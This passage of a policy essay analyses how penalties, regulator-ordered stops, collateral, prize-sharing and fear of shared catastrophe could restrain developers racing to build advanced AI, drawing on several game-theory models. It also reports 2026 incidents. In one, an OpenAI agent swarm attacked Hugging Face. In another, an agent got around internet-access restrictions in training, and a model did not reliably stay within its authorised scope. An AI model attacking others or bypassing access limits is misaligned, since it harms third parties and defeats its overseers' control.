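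An equity fine is particularly useful against a developer that expects an enormous prize. Suppose a violation raises the developer's chance of winning from p to p + Δp, and the developer then loses a fraction s of the company with probability q. The violation is not worthwhile if q × s exceeds Δp / (p + Δp). A developer that could raise its chance of winning from 25 to 26 per cent would be deterred by the certain loss of about 4 per cent of its shares. One that could go from 50 to 60 per cent would have to face losing about 17 per cent, or 33 per cent if it had an even chance of escaping the fine. Managers who believe the prize is worth $100 trillion would expect to give up a share of that amount, so their optimism no longer weakens the penalty.

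A fine paid in shares would still fall on innocent shareholders, and a court may still be reluctant to impose such a large one. The threat of a hostile bid is weak where a founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The state would own its shares before the race was over, which is an improvement on confiscation, but they would keep their value only if the winner kept respecting shareholders' rights.

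In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that since nobody can sue after the worst disasters, courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that show the developer was running a much larger risk. He would allow these awards even if no person had acted maliciously or recklessly.

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind that does $100 million of damage. If a court awards $100 billion after the smaller accident, the developer's expected cost is $1 billion, the same as if it could be made to pay for the disaster.

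Punitive damages for a near miss would penalize a developer during the race, which avoids the problem that nobody may be left to sue after a disaster. But few companies could pay $100 billion, and if the near miss did $100 million of damage, the award would be a thousand times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage would be $900 million, and with a 1% chance of having to pay it, the expected cost would be only $9 million. The plan also depends on a near miss happening before the disaster.

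The damages Weil proposes increase with the danger to the public, not with the prize that tempts the developer. An expected cost of $1 billion would not deter a developer that could gain $14 billion by taking the risk. Some of that $14 billion would come at the expense of its rivals, so the developer might go ahead even if society as a whole would lose.

### Why a stop differs from a fine

A regulator can also order a developer to halt its work, which lowers its chance of winning by h. If a stop is as likely as a fine, the net gain from a violation is

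(Δp − q × h) × V − q × F.

The size of the prize, V, multiplies everything inside the brackets but leaves q × F unchanged. As V grows, the fine matters less, and the sign of Δp − q × h decides the outcome. If q × h is greater than Δp, the stop deters however large the prize is, but if it is smaller, any fixed fine fails once the prize is large enough.

In the bell-curve model of two evenly matched rivals, skipping the three-month test raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to about 60 per cent. The table shows how much of that chance the developer would lose if it were stopped for different lengths of time, and how likely each stop must be to cancel the gain from skipping the test.

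| Length of the stop | Fall in the chance of winning (h) | Probability of a stop needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 points | 100% |
| 6 months | 20 points | 50% |
| 1 year | 37 points | 27% |
| Permanent | 60 points | 16% |

A three-month stop only takes back the time the developer saved by breaking the rule, so even if the stop is certain, the developer ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed. To deter the developer, a permanent stop needs the same probability as confiscating the whole prize, because both leave the developer with nothing. But the regulator can order a permanent stop while it still has power over the company.

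Suppose a developer that skips the test has a 40 per cent chance of being stopped for a year. Skipping the test raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but the risk of a stop lowers it by 15, a net loss of 5 points. That loss is worth $70 billion if the prize is $1.4 trillion and $5 trillion if it is $100 trillion, so a developer with more to win has more reason to run the test. If the developer instead faced a 40 per cent chance of a $600 million fine, the expected penalty would be $240 million, against an expected gain of about $140 billion with the smaller prize.

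If the chance of a stop is only 20 per cent, the violation brings a net gain of about 2.4 points, worth $34 billion for the smaller prize. To cancel that gain, a fine imposed along with the stop would have to be about $170 billion, or about $12 trillion for the larger prize.

The stop has to come before the race ends, so only violations that the regulator discovers in time count towards its probability. Suppose the regulator finds half of all violations, but half of those only after somebody has won. The chance of a timely stop is then 25 per cent, just under the 27 per cent that a one-year stop requires, so skipping the test is again the developer's better option. Deterrence is harder when the finish is closer. If the gap between the finishing dates has a standard deviation of three months instead of a year, the same shortcut raises the chance of winning to 84 per cent, and a one-year stop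 needs a probability of 41 per cent to deter it.

Detecting violations early takes deliberate effort. Coffee pointed out that price-fixing tends to come to light because it involves many companies, whereas one firm can more easily hide an internal safety violation. A skipped test is that kind of violation. Air pollution regulators inspect plants and demand records. According to Atkinson, the EPA can also make companies install monitoring equipment, and it can go to court to stop a violation immediately. A regulator with similar access to AI developers could learn of a missing test within days.

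The stop also has to work. If the developer can keep going at half speed, on computers the regulator doesn't know about or in another country, a one-year stop delays it by only six months, and the required probability rises from 27 to 50 per cent.

Finally, the developer has to believe that the regulator will impose the stop. A long stop would hurt employees and investors much as a huge fine would, and it might let a foreign rival win, so the government would face the political pressure that Coffee described. If the developer thinks the government would back down half the time, a one-year stop deters only if the regulator discovers at least 53 per cent of violations in time.

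## Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe restrains racers

Fines and stops restrain a developer only if a regulator imposes them. The fourth premise leaves out the fear of a disaster that would ruin the developer along with its rivals, which does not depend on a regulator to restrain the developer.

The risk of a shared disaster deters developers much as the risk of confiscation does. Suppose that a developer ends up with nothing if it loses the race or causes a disaster, that a safety test removes all danger, and that the rival runs the test. If skipping the test raises the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, skipping stops being worthwhile once it brings a one-in-six chance of disaster. The threshold is the same for confiscation of the whole prize, and again it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But a test that removed only one percentage point of risk would not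 be worth running if it lowered the chance of winning by the same amount. Managers who value their lives would count a deadly disaster as worse than ending up with nothing. If they consider it ten times as bad as winning is good, an added risk of about one in 106 is enough to make them run the test.

If the rival skips the test, much of the danger exists whatever the developer does, so the developer's own caution reduces the risk by less. Most formal work on AI races deals with this problem.

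*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of an AI race. Each team chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and haste builds the first AI, and the less care it took, the more likely the AI is to cause a disaster that ruins every team. The model includes "enmity", which is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. With no enmity, a team is content to let a more careful rival win. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. In the model, more enmity and more teams can both increase the danger, especially if haste matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

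### Why the size of the disaster can cancel out

In that model, fear of disaster still persuades teams to take some care. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker result. Tan, a finance researcher, first circulated the model in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task a person can. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability π the AI is safe and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. Deploying costs the leader an investment I. The expected payoffs are

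Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, because the follower suffers as much as the leader. A player choosing between the two roles subtracts one line from the other, and the disaster disappears. It prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S) × π × V is greater than I, so the lowest value at which it will race to deploy is

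I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

Suppose that I is $100 billion, π is 0.5, the disaster costs each player $10 trillion (D) and the follower gets nothing. Each player will then race to deploy an AI worth more than $200 billion. That threshold would be the same if the disaster were ten times as bad.

Tan compares this racing threshold of 2 with a survival threshold, the AI's value at which the leader can expect to come out ahead after counting its own disaster losses. The survival threshold is 102 in the example. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the AI was worth 202. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a loss. The commercial prize of $1.4 trillion is 14 units, well inside the region. Leading is then worth −44 and following −50, so each player tries to lead. A worse disaster widens the region. If the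 disaster loss D is 1,000, the survival threshold rises to 1,002 while the racing threshold stays at 2.

Tan's printed condition for the existence of the suicide region does not follow from his formulas. Kapelko (2026) derives the correct one in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*: D must exceed I × S / ((1 − 2S) × (1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, and any risk of disaster creates a suicide region. If the follower gets 40 per cent, the loss from disaster in the example must exceed 4.

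In Tan's model, the chance of a safe AI, π, rises with the length of the research before deployment. If a year of research brings that chance to 50 per cent, his formula gives 58 per cent after three more months. Each player's expected loss from a disaster falls from 50 to 42. But a developer that spends those months on research gets this benefit only if its rival doesn't deploy in the meantime.

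A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. Letting the rival go first then adds 10 units to its expected loss from a disaster, ten times the cost of the investment, so it would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. In this case, a worse disaster speeds up the race. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Penalties that take away the prize would do little to restrain such a developer, because it would race even without the prize.

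### If the rival might wait too

Tan compares leading with letting the rival lead, but leaves out the case in which neither developer deploys, so there is no disaster and both get zero. Suppose the developer with the 14-unit prize believes that if it holds back, its rival will too with probability w. Its expected loss is then (1 − w) × 50 if it holds back and 44 if it deploys, so holding back is better if w is above 12 per cent.

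In general, with nothing for the follower, a player does better to hold back if

w × (1 − π) × D > π × V − I.

The size of the disaster matters again, and a worse one now encourages restraint. If D is 1,000, a 1.2 per cent chance that the rival will wait is enough to make the developer wait too. An enormous prize still outweighs the fear of disaster. If the prize were $100 trillion, or 1,000 units, the developer would deploy even if it were certain that its rival would wait, because its expected gain of 500 would far exceed its expected loss of 50. With that prize and an even chance of its rival waiting, the developer would wait only if it put its own loss from the disaster at about $200 trillion or more.

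Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates the same missing case. In the Cold War, a side that did not strike could expect to survive, so the cost of nuclear war still counted against striking. With the numbers above, the threshold for striking first would be 102 instead of 2. Tan argues that the AI race is different because it has already begun, so each player should assume its opponent will press ahead.

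*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, while a careful country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear a disaster cost c. Before counting c, accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is Δp × V in the notation used for fines.

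If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 16. The table gives one country's payoff for two sizes of disaster.

| Choices | Payoff if the disaster costs 10 | Payoff if the disaster costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, rival careful | 66 | 46 |
| It is careful, rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too leaves the country 16 better off however large the loss from the disaster, which is Tan's cancellation. If the rival is careful, the disaster happens only if the country itself accelerates, so the full loss counts against accelerating. When the loss is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating although both would prefer that neither did. When the loss is above 16, two careful countries both have reason to stay careful, but two accelerating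 countries both have reason to keep accelerating.

The same reasoning changes how large a penalty has to be. If the disaster would mean a loss of 10 and the rival is careful, an expected penalty of just over 6 is enough to keep the country careful. If the rival accelerates, the penalty has to exceed 16. A law can therefore work with smaller fines when a developer expects its competitors to obey it, provided the disaster would be bad enough for that developer. If it expects them to cheat, the fine alone has to deter it.

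Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one succeeds. Both can then agree to be careful and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works better if success in any one round is unlikely, because the countries then care more about the returns they earn along the way. Near the finish, few rounds are likely to remain in which to carry out the threat, so the countries may face a prisoner's dilemma again. Each must also be able to see whether the other is keeping its word.

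### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. In the model, AI safety improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and neither firm cares about harm to anyone else.

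In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Safety advances at g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains extra growth of (1 − g) × α if its rival's behaviour stays the same, but only (1 − g) × (α − β) if the rival speeds up too. If the risk of disaster is below the lower of these two rates, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is between them, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. If it is above the higher rate, racing by both firms is no longer stable.

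In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two rates are 0.5 and 1. A constant disaster risk of 0.9 falls between them. If each firm expects the other to race, both race, although both would earn more by pacing. If a larger reward for being ahead raises α to 3, the two rates become 1 and 1.5, and the same risk is too low to sustain pacing. A large enough prize therefore prevents restraint in this model too, but the disaster matters in a way it does not in Tan's.

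Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety, a higher risk of catastrophe and more patient firms all make restraint easier. But a firm with a lead will keep racing if safety research is far enough behind, because waiting for it to catch up isn't worthwhile. In their model, no firm ever wins for good. Profits rise smoothly with capability, and a firm that has fallen behind can catch up if the leader pauses. The model leaves open whether real developers face something closer to Tan's winner-take-all race.

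The models differ on whether a player's restraint can affect what its rival does. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway. In the other two models, the rival may be waiting to see what the player does. Neither assumption always holds, since a company can trust one competitor and distrust another.

Restraint also depends on whether firms can see each other's progress. In a version of the model by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the parameters above and a constant risk of 0.9, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.61 of the model's time units. A firm that raced in secret for that long would earn about two and a half times as much as its rival. If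 the risk is 0.6, the longest such delay is 0.09, so secrecy undermines pacing most when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

They suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by making internal progress public. The auditors that companies agreed in December to hire under the White House accord would do this only if their findings reached rivals. Tan expects openness to improve safety in some cases and harm it in others. A developer that knows its rival is years away can afford to test thoroughly, but one that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, using a model where teams choose their level of care once. Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make a race safer because firms in their model can respond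 to a rival's move.

### Collateral and prize-sharing

Tan proposes changing the payoffs by requiring a developer to post money before deploying, either in an escrow account or through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The developer would get the money back once the AI proved safe and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Because a third party already holds the money, the state doesn't have to collect a fine from a company that may be unable or unwilling to pay.

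Only the leader risks losing the collateral, so the collateral does not cancel out when a developer compares leading with following. Tan calculates that collateral of 2D, which is 200 units or $20 trillion in the example, raises the racing threshold to the planner's. He accepts that nobody could post that much for a global disaster, but notes that smaller deposits still raise the threshold.

In his text, a developer without a certificate loses its collateral whether or not anything goes wrong, but in his equation it loses the collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens half the time in the example. If the loss were certain, collateral of 2(1 − π)D would be enough. That is 100 units instead of 200 in the example, and it would be only 20 if the AI had a 90 per cent chance of being safe.

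Whether a feasible deposit deters racing could depend on whether the developer is certain to forfeit it or loses it only after a failure. With a $1 trillion deposit that is lost only after a failure, the racing threshold is $1.2 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion prize, so the developer still races. If it is certain to forfeit the same deposit, the threshold is $2.2 trillion and it doesn't race. But OpenAI couldn't post $1 trillion, just as it couldn't pay a fine of that size.

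Collateral is also a fixed sum, so a large enough prize can outweigh it, as with any fixed fine. Tan concedes that if the loser of the race gets almost nothing, forfeiting the collateral becomes "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". In his model this need not be a mistake, since a planner would also deploy an AI worth more than 202 units. But his planner counts only the two players. If a disaster cost the rest of the world ten times as much as it cost each player, the threshold for a planner who counted everyone would be 1,202 units. Deploying an AI worth 1,000 units, or $100 trillion, would then be bad for the world, and collateral of 200 units would not prevent it.

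Prize-sharing reduces the temptation to go first instead of raising the price. Tan's formula for the follower's share that brings the racing threshold up to the planner's is

(1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D),

which is 50/101, or about 0.495, in the example. The loser has to get almost exactly half, and smaller shares achieve surprisingly little.

| Follower's share | Value above which players race to deploy |
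|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
| 25 per cent | $400 billion |
| 40 per cent | $1 trillion |
| 49 per cent | $10 trillion |
| 49.5 per cent | $20.2 trillion |

A share somewhat above 40 per cent is enough to stop the race for the $1.4 trillion prize, but for larger prizes the two players have to end up nearly equal. The required share is so high in Tan's model because the investment is small compared with the disaster. If the investment were 50 units instead of 1, a share of one third would be enough.

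Tan offers the windfall clause as a way to share the prize. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit to donating a large part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. Paying the public does less to discourage racing than paying the loser. If the winner gives half its prize to the public and none to the loser, the racing threshold in the example rises only from 2 to 4. To raise it to 202, the winner would have to give away 99 per cent. A clause meant to restrain racing therefore has to name the competitors as beneficiaries, which would be harder to defend politically than a donation to the world.

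A promise to share the winnings also has to be believable. A winner powerful enough to ignore a fine could refuse to share too, though a rival that still had some power could insist. Sharing also does not remove the incentive to race for a developer that distrusts its rival's safety. Even with an equal split, a developer that rates its own AI ten percentage points safer than its rival's still prefers to go first, to avoid a disaster caused by the rival's AI.

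Kapelko proposes a way to fund safety research without government compulsion. An intermediary would pair laboratories that could benefit from sharing data or computing power, and charge a fee that goes to safety research. As the AI becomes safer, the survival threshold falls until it meets the racing threshold, which closes the suicide region. In a strict winner-take-all race, where the follower gets nothing, the region never closes. In an example where the follower's share is 10 per cent, the AI would have to be more than 99.8 per cent safe for the region to close. Kapelko proves that the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also speeds up AI development.

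### Slowing the developers that cut corners

Disasters can also fall mainly on the developer that causes them. In 2020, Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled such a race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Developers in a large population meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy is more successful. Careful developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but may lose everything they have won.

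If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, careful behaviour spreads unaided only when the chance of such a loss is above 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the developers as a group do better by being careless. Between those two figures, they would all be better off careful but end up careless. So even when the disaster does not cancel out, it has to be very likely to restrain a race for a large prize.

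Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow down a rival that had cut corners, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The sanction also slowed the developer that imposed it. When the sanction was strong enough to stop both, careful behaviour won throughout the range where the developers would otherwise harm themselves. With a weaker sanction and a 75 per cent chance of loss, careless developers made up 34 per cent of the population in the long run, compared with 90 per cent when careful developers could only reward one another with extra speed.

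They also tried a penalty more like a fine, under which a careless developer that was caught lost its earnings for that round, but this made no difference to the results. When the final prize is far larger than the income from each round, only speed matters. This supports the case for stops, which a regulator can impose without slowing careful developers.

When the risk of disaster was below 33 per cent, strong sanctions suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. But the model includes only the developers' losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, the level of risk below which strong sanctions are too strict would be lower.

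In an experiment by Elias Domingos and The Anh Han, people played a simplified version of this race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared their choices with those of language models. Two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but a winner that has always played unsafe may lose everything it has earned, with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version. The loser keeps its smaller earnings.

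Over the average race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe can each expect 59 points. In the 60 per cent version, a player who always plays unsafe against a safe opponent can expect about 49, so neither of two safe players has a reason to switch. But against an opponent who always plays unsafe, a safe player can expect only 5 points and an unsafe one 27. Even at 90 per cent, unsafe play does slightly better than safe play against an unsafe opponent. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the best choice depends on what the other side will do.

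The human players chose the unsafe option in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. Game theory predicted that unsafe play would fall from 98 per cent in the 60 per cent version to 2 per cent in the 90 per cent version, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two groups. Their exploratory analysis suggests that players responded to what their opponent had just done and to whether they were ahead. If executives behave in the same way, what their rivals do may matter more to them than a change in the estimated risk. However, the sums at stake were tiny compared with those in a real race, and the experiment does not test Tan's cancellation because the loser was never at risk.

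Among the language models, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 17 per cent of the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues caution against reading much into such figures. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model outside that comparison, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

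### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy under which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models would lead one to expect this change, because a developer has the most to lose by stopping when a rival is level with it.

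That summer, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

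OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

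Meanwhile, the companies' leaders were talking about slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier", which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to do so. If the leaders meant it, each company had more reason to believe that its rivals would wait. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, that belief makes restraint stable.

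The pauses count against the strongest version of the fourth premise, since no law forced the companies to stop. They also seem to contradict Tan's prediction that "warning shots", disasters too small to end the race, would not slow it unless governments changed the payoffs. But the incidents that led to the pauses threatened the companies themselves with lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Harm that falls on one company does not cancel out, so it can restrain that company in Tan's model. The pauses don't show that fear of a shared catastrophe would also restrain companies.

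Such pauses also reveal little about the size of the prize. In the bell-curve model of two evenly matched rivals, stopping completely for two weeks lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points, worth $21 billion if the prize is $1.4 trillion. If the finishing dates are much more predictable, with a standard deviation of three months, the loss is about 6 points, or $85 billion. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, so it probably gave up much less. A company might accept that loss because it thinks the prize is modest, because it thinks two weeks will not decide the race, or because it expects to lose more from a model it cannot control.

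Shelving a release also differs from leaving the race, because a developer can keep improving a model it does not sell. This widens the gap between what the developer has and what its rivals can see, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The September pause was a bigger sacrifice because it covered training and internal use as well as sales. A company that stopped for many months while it believed a rival was level and still working would provide stronger evidence about the prize. Anthropic's February policy no longer commits the company to stopping in that situation.

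## Whether the first to arrive would take everything

The first premise of the argument about penalties is that being first is worth an enormous amount, but the prize could be any of three quite different things.

The winner might get a large market share, as Google did in internet search. It might get a lasting economic lead, with its AI helping it earn far more than its rivals in many industries for years. Or it might get a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, including governments. People who argue that fines are useless can easily confuse a trillion-dollar market with control of the world, because both are enormous prizes.

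To win any of these prizes, a developer needs a lead that lasts, a model that rivals can't copy, and a way to turn that model into money or power. These conditions are much harder to meet for the larger prizes.

| Prize | How long the lead must last | What rivals must be unable to do | How capability becomes the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market share | Long enough to win customers who then stay | Offer a similar model at a lower price | Sales |
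| Lasting economic lead | Years | Catch up by copying, spying or hiring | Products, factories and capital in many industries |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Until the leader can dominate everyone | Catch up, or stop the leader by force | Military power, or most of the world's output |

### How long leads have lasted so far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. The new leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and for at most 98 days.

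The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but these changes were often from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 for the next 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In 2025 its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also led in succession.

Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The results don't show which model was really better.

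Cheaper rivals aren't far behind the leader. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That gap, 8 points on Epoch's index, is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leader can charge a high price only to customers who need those last four months of progress.

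The investor Nathan Benaich told Fortune (2024) that companies were having to compete on price because their models had become so similar. A unit of output from OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a hundredth of what GPT-4's had cost in March 2023, though part of that fall came from cheaper ways of running the models. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person because others use it. But they see good arguments on both sides about whether some company will find a way to keep its customers.

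A large AI market can therefore exist without a large prize for being first. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in a year when the top position kept changing. If the losers also grow rich, V may be modest even though the industry is worth trillions.

### Why past leads cannot settle the question

The claim that the winner takes everything is about what happens after AI can do most of the work of improving AI. Epoch's data come from a period when people still did most of that work. We would expect to see seventeen short leads whether no such threshold exists or nobody has crossed it yet.

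Almost all the models Epoch AI scores have been released, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could build a long lead that the index would not show. The pace of progress can also change. The top score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to a new generation of models trained to reason step by step.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that whether one project wins decisively depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, even a small lead could be decisive, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together.

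How far ahead the leader stays depends on how capability grows. Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability two months after the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If growth slows down, the ratio shrinks towards one.

If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, capability would in theory reach infinity at a definite date. A leader who stays two months ahead is 1.17 times as capable as the follower a year before that date, three times as capable a month before, and nearly ten times as capable a week before. Real capability cannot reach infinity, but a period of accelerating growth could open a large gap while it lasted.

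### Whether AI research feeds on itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI has started to accelerate in this way. Better AI makes research more productive, research yields more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power.

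Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, has been tripling each year, and that research effort has been tripling too. If so, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. For progress to sustain itself, AI has to supply all of that increase.

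They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. If each point made research 15 per cent more productive, those 4.5 points would multiply research productivity by about 1.9, roughly the doubling needed for AI progress to sustain itself. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent per point, which would multiply productivity by only about 1.5. They conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

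The 9 per cent comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. A survey of technical workers elsewhere found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

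But the 9 per cent estimate is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. The paper lists one estimate in which efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the formula, with the growth in research effort unchanged, lowers the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

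In a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of the model's authors wrote that its calibration was very loose and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. I.J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the model, fully automating that work isn't enough to cause one, because automated researchers also run out of easy discoveries.

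Other measurements from 2026 are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent.

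Yet when METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Each could spend up to $10,000 on computing and other costs. People had already improved the process 82 times, making it 33 times as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low fruit. The robot helps a lot at first, but much less once it has picked that fruit.

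Computing power may limit AI progress more than ideas do. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. Even a million AI systems doing research would have to wait for their experiments to run. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

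The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become excellent at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at business, diplomacy or war. The leader would then be much better at research but have little new power over anyone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, but they warn that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

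### From a better model to power over rivals

A decisive strategic advantage requires a way of turning research ability into control over rivals. The obvious way is military, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a peaceful one, in which a country's economy grows until everyone else's is negligible by comparison.

The argument is that if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more AI workers, who produce more output to invest. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the largest economy pulls further ahead. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth nearly this much, as Forethought acknowledges.

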